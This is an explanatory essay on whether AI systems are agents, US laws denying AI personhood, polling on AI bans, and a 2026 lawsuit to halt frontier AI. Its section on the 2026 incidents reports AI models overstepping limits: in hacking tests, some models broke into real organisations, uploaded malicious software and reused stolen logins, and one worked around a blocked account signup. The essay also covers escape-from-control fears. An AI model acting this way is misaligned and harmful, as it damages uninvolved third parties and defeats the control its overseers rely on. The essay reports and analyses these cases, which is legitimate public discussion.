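Margaryan argues that an agent must act with forethought and intention, monitor its own conduct and reflect on it, and that machines cannot currently do these things. She also rejects the idea of AI as a collaborator, arguing that collaborators must have similar status and be able to bear moral responsibility. In her view, calling machines agents draws attention away from the people who design and control them.

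Much of this dispute is about definitions. A program can meet Harari's by making decisions nobody dictated and still fail Margaryan's, which requires self-reflection. But it has become harder to deny that AI agents have forethought, because they can plan in the ordinary sense of the word. In a test that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, described in September 2026, a model needed an email address to open an account. It needed a phone number to register the address, so it looked for money to buy one. When that failed, it found a free email provider that the website had not blocked.

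Harari's description seems to support limits on what machines may decide, or on building more powerful ones. Margaryan's supports rules for the people who make and use AI. But a company could use either description to shift blame, to the machine if AI is called an agent or to the user if it is called a tool.

The law on dangerous animals does not require this choice. In much of the English-speaking world, someone who keeps a tiger is liable if it injures a visitor, even if the keeper was careful. Courts do not have to decide whether the tiger was a tool or what it intended. A legislature could write a similar rule for AI agents, and both Harari and Margaryan could support it.

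### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have passed laws to stop machines from becoming legal persons, which is one possible consequence of the agent theory. A legal person can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. The status doesn't require a mind, since companies have it.

An Idaho law of 2022 denies personhood to AI, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. Utah's law of 2024 forbids government bodies from granting or recognising personhood in AI, bodies of water, land, plants, animals, the weather and astronomical objects. These lists suggest that the legislators were thinking about rivers at least as much as chatbots. New Zealand had made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and campaigners elsewhere wanted the same for other bodies of water. Idaho also passed its law before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

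Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, deals only with AI and goes further. It would declare AI systems non-sentient, deny them personhood and prevent them from marrying, owning property or managing a company. The people and companies behind a system would remain responsible for any harm it causes.

None of these measures would stop anyone from building or using an AI agent. They would prevent a chatbot from being treated as "a separate legal entity", but the tribunal in *Moffatt* rejected that idea without such a law. People with opposite beliefs could support the Ohio bill, either because they think chatbots are autocomplete and find the idea of a chatbot owning property absurd, or because they think chatbots have a will and want to keep them from gaining power.

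A legal declaration that AI is not sentient governs how courts treat AI, but it can't establish whether AI feels anything. It might reassure some voters, as a message that AI lacks consciousness did in FrameWorks' focus groups.

### Support for bans in 2023

Many Americans were already willing to restrict AI itself in 2023. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed answers from 1,099 adults to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which ran from May to July that year. Respondents rated their agreement with each proposal from 1 to 7, so 4 was neutral. The averages were:

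- 4.90 for government regulation that slows down AI development
- 4.66 for banning the development of AI that is smarter than humans
- 4.64 for a global ban on data centres large enough to train such AI
- 4.82 for a global ban on developing sentience in robots or AI

These averages show mild support, but not what share of people were in favour. Bullock and colleagues estimated how well trust and perceived risk predicted support, adjusting for age, gender, income, education, race, politics and exposure to AI. The table shows the change in support, in standard deviations, for a rise of one standard deviation in each factor.

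| Factor | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | No clear link |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for bans. Someone who rated the risk 1.62 points (one standard deviation) above the average would score about one point higher on support for bans than otherwise similar people. Personal characteristics and exposure to AI alone explained 6% of the variation in support. Adding the three kinds of trust raised this to 20%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%. But respondents answered all these questions in the same survey, and people who already want to ban a technology may call it dangerous for that reason.

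The fear behind these answers was mainly about harms other than extinction. On average, respondents rated their agreement that AI may harm future generations at 5.07, and that it is likely to cause human extinction at 3.86, just below neutral.

Trust in government is associated with more support for bans only when the analysis compares people with the same levels of trust in AI companies and in AI itself. Before any adjustment, people who trusted the government more were no more likely to support bans (r = −0.01). When trust was measured only by the question that asked about it directly, they were somewhat less likely to (r = −0.20). People who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies and AI, and both kinds of trust go with less support for restrictions.

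Bullock and colleagues did not test whether seeing a mind in AI predicts support for bans. Support for banning sentient AI doesn't show this either, since a person may want to prevent the development of machines that feel precisely because they think none exist yet.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 two AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. One of OpenAI's test agents had got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and reported three incidents involving Claude, followed by a fourth in September.

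All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during hacking exercises. Claude was instructed to retrieve secret information from a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that its target was a real company, but treated the company as part of the exercise and attacked it. A third model stopped once it worked out that its target was real.

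In July, Anthropic described these events as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that the internet was simulated. In September it also found fault with the models, saying they showed "biased reasoning", which favoured evidence for carrying on, and "recklessness", a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. To test Mythos 5's stated belief, researchers re-ran it from points in the original record with clearer signs that the systems were real. Its behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous.

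Anthropic conceded that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on Claude's own statements. Steven Schwartz had made a similar mistake when he asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was a real case.

Anthropic defined "recklessness" by what the models do, and it found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise, although the word sounds more like the agent theory than "operational failure" does. The new description also moved responsibility towards Anthropic, because Anthropic had trained the models, while an outside firm had built the faulty test.

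Journalists used more dramatic language. TechSpot wrote that the models "went rogue", and Swenson's (2026) Associated Press article, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, said that ChatGPT had hacked another AI company "on its own". Some specialists disagreed. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* pointed out that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's hacks would have happened without prompting. McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* described OpenAI's incident as "more of a containment story than an attacker story".

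Claude acted only partly on its own. People told the models to break into something, but the models chose their own route, which went through organisations nobody had asked them to attack. Poor containment doesn't explain every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate British government test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online, using internet access the testers had deliberately given it.

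Politicians talked more about the future than about these tests. Senator Bernie Sanders warned that AI smarter than humans "could escape our control", Common Dreams reported, while President Trump played down such fears. Like the parents who testified in the Senate, Public Citizen described the machines as the attackers but held the companies responsible. It wrote that the companies' systems had "attacked other companies", and it blamed "Big Tech" for releasing them without adequate safeguards.

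### Polls before and after the incidents

Many Americans wanted slower AI development well before July 2026. In a 2025 poll reported in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 77% thought companies should get AI right even if that slowed progress. A University of Maryland survey (2025) found that majorities in both parties supported a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, so some support for banning machines that act on their own also predates the incidents.

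The disclosures do not seem to have changed opinion much about the pace of AI. The Next Web reported that in Pew surveys from February 2026 or earlier, roughly two-thirds of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, the figure was 64% (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

The share was about two-thirds, so it could have risen much further. Differences in wording and sampling could hide a change of several points, but probably not a very large one. Some people may have missed the news, and others may have expected something like it. Even if the share had risen, the incidents might not have caused it, because the heads of several AI companies were publicly calling for a slowdown at about the same time.

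The AP-NORC poll also found that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). People can want workers protected without believing that AI has a will.

How many people say they want to stop AI development depends on the alternatives a poll offers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. A Politico poll of 2,064 adults that month seems not to have offered slowing down as an option. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 48% said that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue.

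In the Politico poll, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, so at least 15% of respondents saw such a risk but did not choose a pause. At least 11% chose a pause without calling the risk significant or destruction almost certain. Perceived danger is clearly not the only thing that affects support for bans, even if it predicts that support as well as it did in 2023.

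Politics may have become more important. In the 2023 AIMS survey, conservatives were slightly more supportive of bans than liberals, before adjustment for trust and perceived risk. In the Politico poll, 58% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters wanted a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters. The two surveys used different questions and measures of politics, so this comparison is rough. But Trump had by then dismissed warnings that AI could destroy humanity, and some of his voters may have followed him without changing their view of how chatbots work.

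The CBS poll found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This worry is close to the agent theory, although a person could also worry that a mindless program will go wrong when nobody is watching. As reported, none of these polls compares support for a ban between people who see a mind in AI and people who don't.

### The lawsuit to halt frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing more advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). They also want to bar AI systems from researching more capable AI by themselves (EconoTimes, *California Nonprofits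 Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, 2026).

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
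- releasing advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- releasing systems that hack other people's computers
- releasing systems that can escape their developers' control

The groups also call this conduct a public nuisance, a claim people have traditionally brought over things like polluted water or a blocked road. The claim concerns what a business does to the public, so the groups don't have to prove that a model intended anything.

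The complaint nevertheless describes events in terms of the agent theory. It refers to AI agents "acting without human control" and to systems "autonomously breaking the law", though strictly speaking only people and organisations can break the law. It then calls the systems "unsafe products" and concludes that "Defendants must be stopped". The Raines' complaint against OpenAI also described the chatbot as both an agent and a product.

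Much of the evidence consists of the companies' own warnings. The complaint quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who estimated a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also quotes Sam Altman, who said in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". Altman's remark came more than seven years before ChatGPT existed, so it is poor evidence about the dangers of any particular model. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders sincerely believed such warnings, and 26% thought they were marketing.

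The plaintiffs argue that the companies cannot control their systems because they don't understand them. That argument is too simple, since doctors used some medicines safely long before anyone could explain how they worked. Testing can make a product reasonably safe if it reveals the dangers in advance. Anthropic's admission that its checks before release had not revealed the risk of such serious misbehaviour is therefore better evidence for the plaintiffs than the companies' lack of understanding.

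The companies can cite the same Anthropic assessment against the claim that the risks will only grow as models become more capable. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But the newer models did so only after stating that the situation was simulated, so it is uncertain how they would behave on real systems.

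The judge may also ask why the remedy should be a halt to development. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test computers had been offline, and a court could order companies to isolate their tests instead. The plaintiffs would reply that isolation does nothing about systems already in use, or about future models that might find a way out. This disagreement is about how well safeguards will work, and two people with the same accurate understanding of language models could take opposite sides.

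The incidents probably did not cause Public Citizen to want strict limits, since it had already asked for less humanlike design in *Chatbots Are Not People*. In April 2026, three months before the disclosures, it published *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*, a memo that told lawmakers voters supported "aggressive regulation or prohibition of AI". The group was already campaigning against the industry when the incidents gave it new evidence and perhaps a reason to ask for more.

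No court had ruled on the nonprofits' suit by 13 November. Other plaintiffs had asked for narrower orders. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and OpenAI said afterwards that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The eight states that sued in October want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Slowing down also carries a legal risk. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes a suit accusing the four companies of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown.
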